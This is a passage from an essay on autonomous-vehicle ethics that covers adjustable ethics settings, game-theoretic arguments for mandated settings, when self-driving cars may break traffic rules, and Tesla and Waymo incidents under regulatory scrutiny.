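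The surveys also conflict with Berkey's view that drivers owe cyclists more consideration than their vulnerability alone would justify, because cyclists impose so little danger on others. In the German results, cyclists got slightly more room than a car with one person in it, even though the cyclist and the car's occupant would each die in a collision. In the eight-country survey, no country's participants favoured cyclists beyond what their greater vulnerability would explain. But participants recorded only a position, without their reasons, and were given no argument for treating the person who brings the danger differently. A company could cite their answers as evidence against giving cyclists that extra consideration, but not for giving its own customers priority, since participants who imagined themselves as the customer didn't ask for it.

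## Whether occupants may choose how the car drives

People disagree about how much weight a car should give its occupant's safety, and it isn't obvious that a manufacturer or a government should decide for them. One option is to let each occupant choose. Tesla already offers named driving profiles in its driver assistance, and many ordinary cars have a sport mode. But a setting that affects how close the car passes to a cyclist lets the occupant change the cyclist's risk.

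### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a control with which passengers tell the car whose lives to put first in an unavoidable crash. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode, it does the reverse. In impartial mode, it minimises the number of deaths. Passengers could change the setting from trip to trip, for instance when they have a child on board.

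Outcomes on real roads are uncertain, so the proposal also includes a knob that turns smoothly from 0 to 1. Its setting is the weight given to the passenger's life, and 1 minus the setting is the weight given to an outsider's. The car multiplies each person's weight by their risk of death and chooses the action with the lower score. Suppose that swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and carrying on has a 70 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. With the knob at 0.5, swerving scores 0.25 and carrying on scores 0.35, so the car swerves. At 0.6, the scores are 0.30 and 0.28, so it carries on.

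The same knob could control everyday driving. In the gap between the lorry and the cyclist, turning it from 0.75 to 0.8 raises the weight on the occupant's risk from three to four times the weight on anyone else's. That is enough to move the car from the middle towards the cyclist, and the occupant would not know they had caused this.

### What the law and insurers would make of it

Contissa and colleagues think the knob would solve a legal problem. Many legal systems excuse people who harm someone to escape a serious danger, provided that they didn't cause the danger, couldn't otherwise avoid it and acted in proportion to it. This defence of necessity might protect a driver who saves their own life by staying on course and killing several pedestrians. It would not protect a programmer who wrote the same choice into the car, because the programmer's life was never in danger. With the knob,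 the passenger whose life is in danger makes the choice, so the defence may apply again.

This defence seems doubtful, because the car, the crash and the dead pedestrians are the same whether the occupant or the programmer chooses the setting. Drivers are excused partly because they act under terrible pressure, and someone who chooses a setting at home the evening before is under no more pressure than the programmer. The defence would also hardly apply to everyday settings, because nobody is in immediate danger when a car comes up behind a cyclist, and the car can avoid the danger by waiting.

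Even where necessity excuses a crime, passengers might still have to pay compensation. Contissa and colleagues therefore expect insurers to charge more, or cover less, when someone chooses a selfish setting. They also see a limit to how selfish a setting the law could allow. With the knob at 0.95, for example, the car would run over a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10 per cent chance of death. They leave each legal system to set that limit.

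A higher premium might not deter people. On the earlier figures, driving at 55 km/h instead of 50 adds about 30 cents' worth of fatal risk to a 10 km trip. If half of that falls on outsiders, an insurer that charged for all of it would collect 15 cents a trip, or $75 a year from a commuter who makes 500 trips. The commuter would save about $180 worth of time a year and still gain about $30 after subtracting the premium and $75 for their own added risk. Policies usually cap what they pay for a death far below $13 million, so the real surcharge would probably be smaller.

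The philosopher Patrick Lin had already called adjustable ethics a terrible idea in a 2014 Wired article. Lin objects that such a setting makes the customer answerable for the harm and lets the manufacturer avoid its own duty to decide well. A customer may never have thought about how to weigh a stranger's life against their own, whereas the manufacturer has engineers, lawyers and crash data. Offering the choice is also a decision by the manufacturer. Contissa and colleagues accept part of this argument, and cite Lin in saying that a manufacturer would share liability if its knob allowed an illegal setting.

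### How free choice could leave everyone worse off

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) argue that everyone would be safer if the state imposed one setting on all cars. In an example of theirs that Pan (2022) summarises in *Autonomous cars*, three people are travelling in two cars, a crash is unavoidable, and either car is equally likely to be the one whose software decides who dies. If both cars minimise deaths, one person dies. If both protect their own occupants, two people die when the car carrying one person decides, and one dies when the car carrying two decides, an average of 1.5 deaths. Someone who doesn't know which seat they will be in has a one-in-three chance of dying if the cars minimise deaths and a one-in-two chance if they protect their own occupants.

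People might still choose the selfish setting because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse when all act selfishly than when all cooperate. In an invented example, Ann and Ben often meet on the road, and each starts with 10 units of risk. A selfish setting lowers the user's own risk by 2 and raises the other person's by 5.

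| | Ben considerate | Ben selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann considerate** | Ann 10, Ben 10 | Ann 15, Ben 8 |
| **Ann selfish** | Ann 8, Ben 15 | Ann 13, Ben 13 |

If Ben is considerate, Ann can cut her risk from 10 to 8 by choosing the selfish setting. If Ben is selfish, she can cut it from 15 to 13. Ben is in the same position, so both choose the selfish setting, and each ends up with a risk of 13 instead of the 10 they would face if both were considerate. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* recounts the argument that even well-meaning people would eventually notice others taking advantage of them and switch to the selfish setting. Gogoll and Müller want governments to prevent this by requiring manufacturers to follow one maxim: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

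### What the argument assumes

The result holds only if the selfish setting harms others more than it helps its user. If it lowered the user's risk by 5 and raised the other person's by only 2, Ann and Ben would both end up at 7, and a ban would make them less safe.

They also have to endanger each other about equally. Suppose Ann rides in a heavy car, so that Ben's selfish setting raises her risk by only 1. When both are selfish, she faces 9 units of risk, fewer than the 10 she would face if both were considerate, so she has no selfish reason to support the rule, though Ben needs it as much as before.

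Some everyday conflicts have a different structure. If two cars insist on the same gap in traffic, they may crash, so the best response to an aggressive car is to let it in. Game theorists call this situation chicken. It would probably lead to a mixture of aggressive and cautious cars, as in Loro's example of cars merging, with the cautious ones losing out every time.

An insurer could also resolve the dilemma by charging more for the selfish setting. If the surcharge were more than Ann's 2 units of extra safety were worth to her, she would choose the considerate setting without a mandate. The commuter's $75 suggests that the surcharge might have to be higher than the harm to outsiders alone would justify.

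The most doubtful assumption is that people would choose selfishly. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64 per cent of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves, but other evidence suggests that people are less selfish. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) sets out the argument as a game with four players. Each gets 16 points if all cooperate and 8 if none do, while a lone cooperator gets 4 and the other three get 12 each. The paper's experiments used the same structure without the points. Americans recruited online programmed a car either to hit five pedestrians or to swerve into a wall and endanger its driver. Most chose the wall, though fewer did so as the driver's risk rose. In the last experiment, participants became more selfish when the other players were selfish, as Gogoll and Müller would expect, but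 not all of them ended up selfish.

These experiments suggest that a few selfish users could influence the rest, which is a reason to set limits early, before people get used to driving among aggressive cars. Like the surveys of buyers, though, the experiments can't show what people would do with their own cars.

### Whether a mandate would put buyers off

In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022), Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues argue that letting people choose their car's crash setting might save more lives, because it would persuade more of them to give up driving. They surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. Before hearing anything about crash settings, 74 per cent of the British participants said they were likely to buy a driverless car. When they imagined that every car had the same setting, only 47 per cent said so, even for the most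 popular setting. In Japan, the figure fell from 82 to 60 per cent.

About 77 per cent of the British participants were likely to buy a self-driving car under at least one of the three settings, assuming all cars had that setting. Under free choice, someone who wants cars to protect pedestrians would share the road with cars that don't. The survey didn't measure whether they would still buy one, so the figure is only limited evidence for free choice.

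The answers also changed with the imagined situation. When asked only which car they would prefer to buy, 23 per cent of the British participants chose one that saved its occupants. This rose to 57 per cent when they imagined that a young relative would often be a passenger. When the relative was often a pedestrian instead, 50 per cent chose a car that saved pedestrians. If people's choice of setting depends this much on where their relatives are, it is hard to see it as a settled moral view.

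Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that governments could let occupants choose at first, then impose a single setting after most human-driven cars had gone. This might work for rare crashes. It is a worse idea for passing distances, because cyclists would face the extra risk throughout the transition.

### The pedestrian has no setting to choose

Ruth, the pedestrian who never rides in a car, isn't a player in this game because she has nothing to offer Ann and Ben in return for their restraint. Ann and Ben can each threaten to be as selfish as the other, and both gain from a rule that stops them.

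Suppose a different setting lowers the user's risk by 2, has no effect on people in other cars, and raises Ruth's risk by 5. If Ann and Ben both choose it, each of their risks falls from 10 to 8, while Ruth's rises from 10 to 20. Both drivers are better off, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, and self-interest gives them no reason to ask for a ban. Moving towards a cyclist to stay clear of a lorry is similar, since it makes both the occupant and the lorry driver safer.

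So the prisoner's dilemma supports a rule that protects drivers from one another, but it can justify protecting pedestrians only if the drivers also walk or care about people who do. Gogoll and Müller's maxim covers everyone affected, but its protection of Ruth has to rest on fairness, for instance on what people would agree to if they didn't know whether they would be driving or walking. Bracanović reaches a similar conclusion about selfish settings by appealing to consent. We can presume that a delivery driver agrees to bring us a pizza, but not that he agrees to be run over so that our car can avoid a truck.

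Bracanović objects to mandatory settings too, because the state would be sacrificing some people to save others, and concludes that cars should have no rules for choosing between lives. Cars may be able to do without such rules in crashes, but not in everyday driving, since every car has to pass cyclists at some distance.

### Which choices belong to the occupant

The best argument for letting occupants choose is that people should run their own lives. Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020) make this argument in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, using a borrowed definition of autonomy as "the authority to make decisions of practical importance to one's life". Whether to take the scenic route is such a decision for the occupant, but how much room to leave a cyclist mainly affects the cyclist's life.

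Soltanzadeh and colleagues would let occupants give their own protection extra weight, but would allow regulators to forbid settings that discriminate by race or gender. They argue that the duty to protect others from harm outweighs the duty to respect users' choices. This argument would equally justify forbidding a setting that makes the car tailgate.

A workable rule is to let occupants choose any setting that doesn't put outsiders at more risk than the default would. They could also choose to be more considerate than the default, for instance by having the car slow down to let others merge, as Soltanzadeh and colleagues suggest. Regulators would then only need to limit how selfish a setting can be, rather than impose the single setting for everyone that Gogoll and Müller propose.

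| Setting | Who mainly bears the effect | Occupant's choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin temperature, music | Occupant | Yes |
| Scenic or direct route | Usually the occupant | Yes, unless it sends more traffic past people on foot |
| Gentle braking | Occupant, if the car still brakes hard when it must | Yes, with that condition |
| Higher speed | Occupant and outsiders | Only within a limit that protects outsiders |
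| Shorter following distance | Occupant and people in the car ahead | Only within such a limit |
| Closer passing distance | Cyclists and pedestrians | Only to leave more room |

A setting labelled "comfort" can also affect other people's safety. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. For a red light 100 metres away, gentle braking affects only the occupant's comfort. But suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead and the car takes half a second to react. If the setting still limited the car to gentle braking, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 36 km/h, whereas with hard braking it would stop in time. Occupants should therefore be free to choose the setting only if the car ignores it in an emergency.

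### Emergencies and slow cars

Suppose a passenger is having a heart attack 10 km from a hospital. Driving at 80 km/h instead of 50 would get them there four and a half minutes sooner. On the fourth-power rule and the earlier baseline, this adds about one chance in 3.6 million that somebody dies on the road. A lone car speeding through a town might be far more dangerous than that, so suppose the added risk is a hundred times higher, or one in 36,000. If arriving sooner improves the passenger's chance of survival by even one in a thousand, a modest figure invented for this example, the faster trip is still well worth the risk. Even Endörfer's strict view could allow it, because the extra risk to outsiders is imposed to protect a life.

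People who are merely late would also press the emergency button. On these figures, the button would still do more good than harm with fewer than about 35 false alarms for each real emergency. A company could limit false alarms by connecting the passenger to a human operator, who could also advise whether to stop and wait for an ambulance instead. An emergency is therefore a good reason for a temporary exception, but not for an aggressive setting that is available every day.

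A slow car is the opposite case. A nervous passenger might choose 40 km/h on a country road where everyone else wants to do 60. Over 5 km, ten cars stuck behind would each lose two and a half minutes. Passengers should usually be free to make this choice, because a delay is not an injury and they have some claim to a ride that doesn't frighten them. A stronger objection than the delay is that impatient drivers may overtake dangerously. Those drivers would be mainly to blame, but the manufacturer can foresee the risk and could have the car pull over when a queue forms. On a motorway, where a very slow car is itself a hazard, the software should refuse the setting or take another road.

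### Who answers for an aggressive profile

Suppose a manufacturer offers a driving profile called "Brisk", a passenger selects it, and the car hits a cyclist while passing closer than it normally would. The passenger chose the profile by its name and could have guessed that it meant more risk for somebody. But the manufacturer decided how the profile would drive, including how much room the car would leave when passing, and it tested the profile, gave it an attractive name and put it on the screen.

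Soltanzadeh and colleagues argue that adjustable settings make responsibility clearer, since manufacturers are responsible for providing the settings and users for what they choose. They worry that without such settings, nobody might be responsible for what a car does. That seems too pessimistic, because a company that sells a car with a fixed passing distance is responsible for that distance. Letting customers choose the distance makes them responsible too, but it doesn't necessarily make the company less responsible.

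The manufacturer also knows much more than its customers about the consequences. Suppose "Brisk" means driving at 55 km/h instead of 50, and 200,000 commuters use it. On the earlier figures, each commuter adds about one chance in 86,000 a year that somebody dies. A commuter can easily ignore that risk, but the company should expect two or three extra deaths a year. Because the company could foresee the total, unlike its customers, it can't defend itself by saying that each of them made a personal choice. If it couldn't justify imposing that risk as a default, letting customers switch the setting on doesn't justify the risk either.

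How much blame the user deserves depends on what they knew and could do. A supervising driver who selects an aggressive profile can still override it near a cyclist, but a robotaxi passenger who chose "Brisk" and then fell asleep can't. That passenger may deserve some criticism for wanting a faster trip at greater risk to others, but the company decided how close the car would come to them.

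## Speeding, rule-breaking and assertive driving in practice

A driving profile like the invented "Brisk" can be legal and still put cyclists at more risk. Some real cars have broken traffic rules, in at least one case because engineers programmed them to. A company that programs a car to break a rule needs a better reason than a company choosing between two legal speeds, because the rule usually exists to protect the people the car endangers.

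### When a car may break a traffic rule

If a child runs into the road and the only way to miss her is to cross a solid line into an empty lane, the car should cross the line. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) try to define the limits of this permission. One of them, the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the project grew out of Ford's policy of always following the law. He and his Ford collaborators wanted to know whether that policy should apply to automated driving.

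Their answer is that a car should obey every explicit traffic rule unless four conditions hold:

1. A collision is imminent.
2. The car can't avoid it while obeying the rules.
3. The software predicts that obeying would do more harm.
4. Breaking the rule doesn't breach the car's duty of care to another road user.

A car may therefore exceed the speed limit to get clear of an oncoming vehicle when braking wouldn't help, but not to finish a lane change sooner. Saving the occupant time is never a reason to speed.

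The conditions follow the legal defence of necessity, which in Florida, for example, covers only real and imminent danger, so it would not cover a passenger who is late for a meeting. A Texas court has held that drivers may leave their lane, when prudent, to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

In one respect, the principles are stricter than the law they are based on. D'Amato and colleagues cite a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, where the judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code." But their first condition covers only collisions. Read literally, it would require a car to keep to the speed limit while its passenger had a heart attack, unless the engineers relied on a separate exception for anything else the law permits.

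Rule-breaking lacks a legal defence, and D'Amato and colleagues also have a good political argument for obedience. If self-driving cars keep to posted limits, a city can slow all of them at once by lowering a limit from 50 km/h to 30, whereas it has to persuade human drivers to comply or catch those who don't. A company that thinks a rule slows traffic without making anyone safer should ask regulators to change it for everyone.

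Hardly anyone would condemn a driver for rolling through a stop sign at three in the morning with nobody in sight, but a self-driving fleet's software has to estimate over and over whether anyone is there. If it wrongly judges a junction to be empty once in a million times, and the fleet rolls through ten million stop signs a day, then ten times a day a car will fail to stop when someone is there. That person may have stepped out because cars are supposed to stop, and a blind pedestrian has little else to rely on.

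A more serious objection is that the fourth condition is too strict. D'Amato and colleagues forbid the car to breach its duty to one person in order to get a better result for another, and they count any collision as a harm, regardless of severity. Suppose the car can avoid a pedestrian only by scraping the side of an occupied car in the next lane. The principles seem to require it to brake and hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues want to prevent anyone from being used as a means of protecting somebody else, but most people would surely accept a dented door to save a stranger's life.

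The principles also allow most everyday trade-offs. American traffic codes require a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, which someone has to translate into a specific number of metres. Where a rule calls for judgement, D'Amato and colleagues let the car choose whatever improves its own or other people's mobility without creating "an unreasonable risk". So a car may cross the centre line to get around a double-parked van if the law allows crossing for an obstruction and the way is clear.

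To build the duty of care into a planner, D'Amato and colleagues draw boundaries around the car. When other road users are outside the widest boundary, the car can respond to them gently enough to keep the ride comfortable. A narrower boundary marks the minimum distance that satisfies the duty of care, which can be larger for a pedestrian than for another car. The software may trade comfort against progress as long as it keeps that minimum distance. The design is sensible, but the important decision is how large to make the minimum. D'Amato and colleagues say that applying the law in this way requires no "endless philosophical debate", but somebody still has to decide how much room a cyclist is due, and the word "reasonable" doesn't specify a distance.

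### A late passenger, a cyclist and a double line

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put such a case to 18 specialists in automated vehicles. A self-driving car is taking a passenger to an important meeting and will arrive on time if it keeps its speed. It comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half that speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is currently empty, and no safe passing zone is in view.

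The experts consistently put safety first, but they were flexible about the rule. Suryana and colleagues used the experts' answers to build a framework that lets a car depart from the law, within limits, when strict obedience would undermine something important and departing is well justified. D'Amato and colleagues would keep the car behind the cyclist because no collision is imminent and the rule is explicit.

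Some invented speeds show what is at stake. If the car normally does 50 km/h and the cyclist 25, following for a kilometre costs the passenger 72 seconds. The car has three options:

| Option | Breaks the rule? | Effect on others | Effect on passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | No | The cyclist has a car behind, which is harmless if it keeps its distance | 72 seconds late |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | Not the rule about the line | The cyclist gets very little room | On time |
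| Cross the lines | Yes | The cyclist gets plenty of room, but an oncoming driver may be in danger | On time |

Squeezing past keeps the car on its side of the lines but is probably the worst of the three options for the cyclist. The best argument for flexibility in following the rules is that a car that always obeyed the markings but otherwise tried to save time would be more dangerous than one that crossed them carefully.

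But the rule against crossing double lines also protects people the car can't see yet. Passing the cyclist takes a little over four seconds if the car has to gain 30 metres. In that time it covers 60 metres, and so does an oncoming car at the same speed, so the passing car needs about 120 metres of clear road. Engineers usually paint double lines where drivers can't count on seeing that far. An empty lane is weak evidence that the lane will stay empty, and waiting a minute avoids the problem. Where the view is good and the lines serve no purpose, legislators can make an exception, as several American states have done for passing cyclists.

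Suryana and colleagues found their experts through referrals and their own contacts, and 12 of the 18 were academics. The interviews are a good source of reasons, but they can't show how common any opinion is among engineers, let alone among cyclists.

Suppliers make a broader case for flexibility. Aptiv's *Reaching Safety at Scale May Involve Some "Rule Breaking"* gives the examples of stopping at a green light for a jaywalker and crossing a solid line to get around a double-parked truck. Neither is a hard case, because a green light doesn't entitle a driver to hit a pedestrian, and many traffic codes already let drivers go around an obstruction. These examples show that software must determine which rule takes priority when two conflict, but they don't support breaking a rule to save time.

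Gerdes was once more permissive. Gerdes and Thornton (2016) argued against programming traffic laws as limits that a car can never cross, because human drivers seem to treat most of them as somewhat flexible. That describes drivers accurately, but it is a poor guide for a planner, because if the planner weighs the speed limit against other goals, saving enough time can outweigh obeying it.

### Keeping to the limit when nobody else does

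Companies have a better argument for breaking speed limits in fast traffic. If everyone else on a motorway is doing 115 km/h in a 100 zone, a car that stays at 100 makes other drivers brake and change lanes around it. In 2014, Dmitri Dolgov, one of the two Google engineers behind the lane-position patent, told Reuters that Google's cars would go up to 10 mph over the limit when the traffic around them was speeding, because staying slower could be dangerous.

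The evidence that driving slower than surrounding traffic raises crash risk is mixed. In 1964, the American researcher David Solomon found that cars travelling well below or well above the average speed on rural highways crashed more often than cars near it. But some slow cars in such data are slow because they are turning or joining the road, which is dangerous for other reasons. A 2001 study of rural roads in South Australia by Craig Kloeden and colleagues found that risk rose steeply for faster cars but didn't rise for slower ones.

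A rough calculation also suggests that the slow car is less alarming than it seems. A driver doing 115 km/h gains on a car doing 100 by about four metres a second, so a driver 100 metres behind has about 24 seconds to notice it and pull out. Speeding up from 100 to 115 would give the self-driving car 32 per cent more kinetic energy to dissipate in a crash. It can reduce the danger of being slower by keeping to the slow lane, which is legal and easy.

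Matching the speed of traffic may still be safer on some motorways. D'Amato and colleagues would forbid speeding even there, because the general danger of being slower isn't an imminent collision. That seems too strict if a company can show with its own data that people outside the car are safer when its cars match the traffic. The argument for matching traffic fails in towns. If traffic is doing 50 in a 30 zone, joining in might spare the driver behind some irritation, but it is much more dangerous for anyone crossing the road.

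### Tesla's rolling stops and "Mad Max"

In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because its driver assistance, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, could roll through stop signs. According to Tesla's recall report, a car would do this at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) at junctions where every direction has a stop sign, but only if the road had a low speed limit and the car had a good view and detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla removed the feature with a software update after meeting NHTSA officials, and said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by it.

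Tesla's rolling stops are as clear a case of trading safety for convenience as any in the record. The software's list of conditions for them shows that somebody at Tesla decided a second or two of the occupant's time was worth a small chance of rolling past a person the sensors had missed. Stop signs are there because people who look quickly and see nobody are sometimes wrong. That reason still applies even though, as Tesla could fairly have answered, human drivers roll through stop signs every day, usually with less care about who is nearby.

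In October 2025, Tesla added a driving profile called "Mad Max". According to the release notes, it drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing "Hurry" profile. NHTSA said that it had contacted Tesla for more information and that the human behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

Mad Max is also designed to trade other drivers' room and reaction time for a benefit to the occupant. The notes advertise the benefit but don't include how much room or time other drivers lose. On an empty motorway, they might lose hardly any. In heavy traffic, frequent lane changes mean frequent moves into gaps that other people were using as a safety margin. The notes don't show how often cars using the profile have broken the law or hurt anyone, which would require crash figures for each profile.

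### The federal inquiry into red lights and wrong lanes

The same month, NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation of about 2.88 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving after connecting 58 reports of traffic violations to the software. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody. Reuters (2025) reported that Tesla did not immediately comment but issued a software update that week.

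Many of the reports concerned red lights. In six crashes, a Tesla with the software engaged ran a red light at a junction and collided with another vehicle. Other reports described cars entering oncoming lanes or driving straight on from turn-only lanes. Some owners complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

These incidents look much more like errors than like decisions to put others at risk for the occupants' benefit. At least some of the cars that ran red lights had first come to a complete stop. A planner set to save time at red lights would be unlikely to stop and then go while the light was still red, but one that misread the signal might. Some owners also said the car's screen showed the wrong colour. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since fixed the problem there, which suggests a fault in how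 the software handled that junction.

NHTSA (2025) followed up on 3 December with a long list of questions for Tesla. By then it had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media accounts. The increase might reflect worse driving, or just publicity about the investigation. The number of reports is also hard to interpret without the distance driven, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide month by month.

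NHTSA's most useful questions for telling a trade-off from an error concern what the software had detected and planned. For every crash, the agency asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including how the car had classified the traffic signal, whether that classification was correct, and what the car planned to do. A car that mistook a red light for green made an error. If a car correctly classified the light as red and planned to drive through it anyway, someone would have to explain why the planner allowed that. NHTSA also asked Tesla to list relevant software changes and the reason for each.

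When NHTSA opened the inquiry, it said it might include other kinds of violation. But in its letter to Tesla, it asks about signals, signs and lane markings and does not mention speeding or driving profiles. NHTSA is therefore concentrating on what are probably mistakes, and may never examine the Mad Max profile, in which Tesla openly offers more speed.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week earlier, the company told NHTSA (2026) that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could check about 300 a day. It asked for more time again in February, and Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site, called this a pattern of delays. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) then gave Tesla until 13 April to answer the questions about its own tests and software changes, which are the most likely to reveal a deliberate choice. That March memo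 is the latest step in the inquiry's public file. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the inquiry has led to a recall or a finding against Tesla.

NHTSA has other investigations of the same software. Electrek reports that one concerns crashes in glare, fog and other poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian, and that the agency has upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. Another concerns how Tesla reports crashes. The software's failure to detect that poor visibility has impaired the cameras appears to be a malfunction. Tesla's decision to let cars keep driving with so little margin for that failure is closer to a trade-off between occupants' benefit and other people's safety.

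### Crashes that outsiders can't classify

In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 drove past a stop sign in New Jersey and hit a Honda that was turning left, killing the Honda's 82-year-old driver. Local reports treated it as an ordinary crash. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a report in which Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was "Verified Engaged". American carmakers must file such reports when the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact.

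Electrek found another fatal crash in the same data, in which a Tesla with driver assistance engaged was travelling at 104 mph on a road that Tesla categorised as a "Street". Tesla had redacted the description of the crash and the software version.

Both crashes may be evidence that the software drives recklessly. However, "engaged" can mean Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, as well as Full Self-Driving, and a driver can press the accelerator while the software steers. Without the redacted details, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether the software missed the stop sign, or whether the software or the driver chose the speed. Tesla may have commercial reasons for withholding these details, but while it does, it can't expect the public to assume the most innocent explanation.

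In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 cars, relies on three links to videos and reports no crashes. NHTSA hasn't decided whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, the cars could have missed a sign, used an out-of-date map or been deliberately set to tolerate speeding. Tesla would be answerable in any of these cases, because the cars have no supervising driver.

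### The Belgian test

Johanna.be, a Belgian road-safety group, tested Tesla's supervised system in areas with low speed limits and many pedestrians or cyclists. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the car averaged 44 km/h in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones. The system showed the driver the wrong limit in 90 per cent of the zones. It would recognise a 30 km/h sign and, moments later, continue at 50 km/h.

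The group also tested the software on six cycle streets, where bicycles have priority and Belgian law forbids cars to overtake them. The software didn't show the correct speed limit on any of them. It repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, and the supervising driver had to stop it several times. Elsewhere, however, it drove fairly courteously around cyclists, often yielding before it had to.

Landymore reports the results for the 30 km/h zones only as percentages, without the number of zones tested, and includes no reply from Tesla. Johanna.be campaigns for safer streets, so a second test by someone else would be useful. But anyone with the same car could easily check the errors on the screen, and a group trying to make Tesla look bad would probably not have praised the car's courteous driving.

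In the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead, a car doing 30 km/h stops in time, but one doing 44 km/h hits them at about 34 km/h. Driving at the higher speed saves the occupant 19 seconds over a 500-metre zone.

Even so, the test mostly shows error rather than a deliberate choice by Tesla. The screen showed the wrong limit, as if the software had detected the sign but something else, perhaps a map, had overridden it. If Tesla had set the car to ignore 30 limits, the screen would presumably have shown 30 while the car drove at 44. Software that couldn't recognise a cycle street would also overtake there without anyone having decided that it should. The car's yielding elsewhere fits this explanation, since a planner set to put speed ahead of cyclists would probably do so everywhere.

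EVwire reports that an official 5,000 km test before approval was designed to cover situations particular to Belgium, including bicycle streets, so the need to handle these streets was already known. The test doesn't show whether Tesla knew that its software couldn't recognise them. If Tesla did know and released the software in Belgium anyway, it accepted a risk to cyclists so that its customers could have the product sooner.

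Tesla would probably answer that a human is supervising. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which approved the system, also stresses that the driver remains responsible. The Johanna.be driver did intervene on the cycle streets. But a driver who sees 50 on the screen may well believe it, especially after missing the sign, which makes the software's mistake harder to notice and correct.

### Waymo's move to assertive driving

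For years people mocked robotaxis for being timid, and WardsAuto reported that observers compared Google's early self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, to an overly cautious elderly driver. During 2025, passengers and other drivers in San Francisco noticed that Waymo's cars were changing lanes and pulling away more like local taxis. Late that year, Waymo's Chris Ludwick told the Wall Street Journal that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" and couldn't have expanded in such a busy city otherwise.

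Waymo made the change deliberately, but that doesn't mean it put other road users at risk for its passengers' benefit. A car that takes its turn promptly at a four-way stop endangers nobody and saves everyone time, including the people behind it. If it also starts to move before a pedestrian has finished crossing, it puts the pedestrian at risk to save its passenger time. Waymo has given general reasons for the change but hasn't published how much room its cars left people before and after it, so the public can't tell how much of the change was harmless and how much put others at risk.

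The school-bus cases are more troubling. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, somebody filmed a Waymo in Atlanta driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes by Waymos since the start of the school year, several of them after the company sent out a software update meant to solve the problem. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars to fix the software. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, opened an inquiry the next month.

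Waymo's cars appear to have passed school buses by mistake. Nobody has produced evidence that Waymo chose this behavior, and a company is unlikely to want it. The Atlanta car stopped before going around the bus, which suggests that it detected the bus but incorrectly determined when it was allowed to proceed. Training the cars to wait less behind stationary vehicles may have made the error more likely, in which case the push for assertiveness put children at greater risk, but this is speculation without Waymo's data.

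The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, until it had solved the problem. Waymo kept the service running, and the district continued to report violations. Stopping for a few hours a day would have cost the company fares and made its passengers find another ride. Waymo knew about the danger by then, so continuing, unlike the original fault, was a deliberate choice to accept a risk to children in exchange for fares and its passengers' convenience.

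On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), several cars had entered a section of freeway closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

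Driving into a closed road is probably an error, since it gains the passenger nothing. The attempt to pass the patrol cars could also be an error, if the software misclassified them as broken-down vehicles. But an assertive taxi also goes around stationary obstacles on ordinary streets without waiting long. If that explains the attempt, the planner worked as Waymo intended, but the intended behaviour was wrong for the situation. Engineers would then need to change when the car drives assertively, as well as what it recognises.

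### How much boldness the companies can defend

The companies' best defence is that overly cautious driving is dangerous too. A car that hesitates in the middle of a junction confuses other road users, and one that brakes for harmless objects such as plastic bags is more likely to be hit from behind. Google said that its cars had been in about a dozen crashes in six years and had caused none of them, and in most, another driver had hit the Google car from behind. Impatient drivers may also overtake a slow car where they can't see far enough ahead, and could hit an oncoming cyclist.

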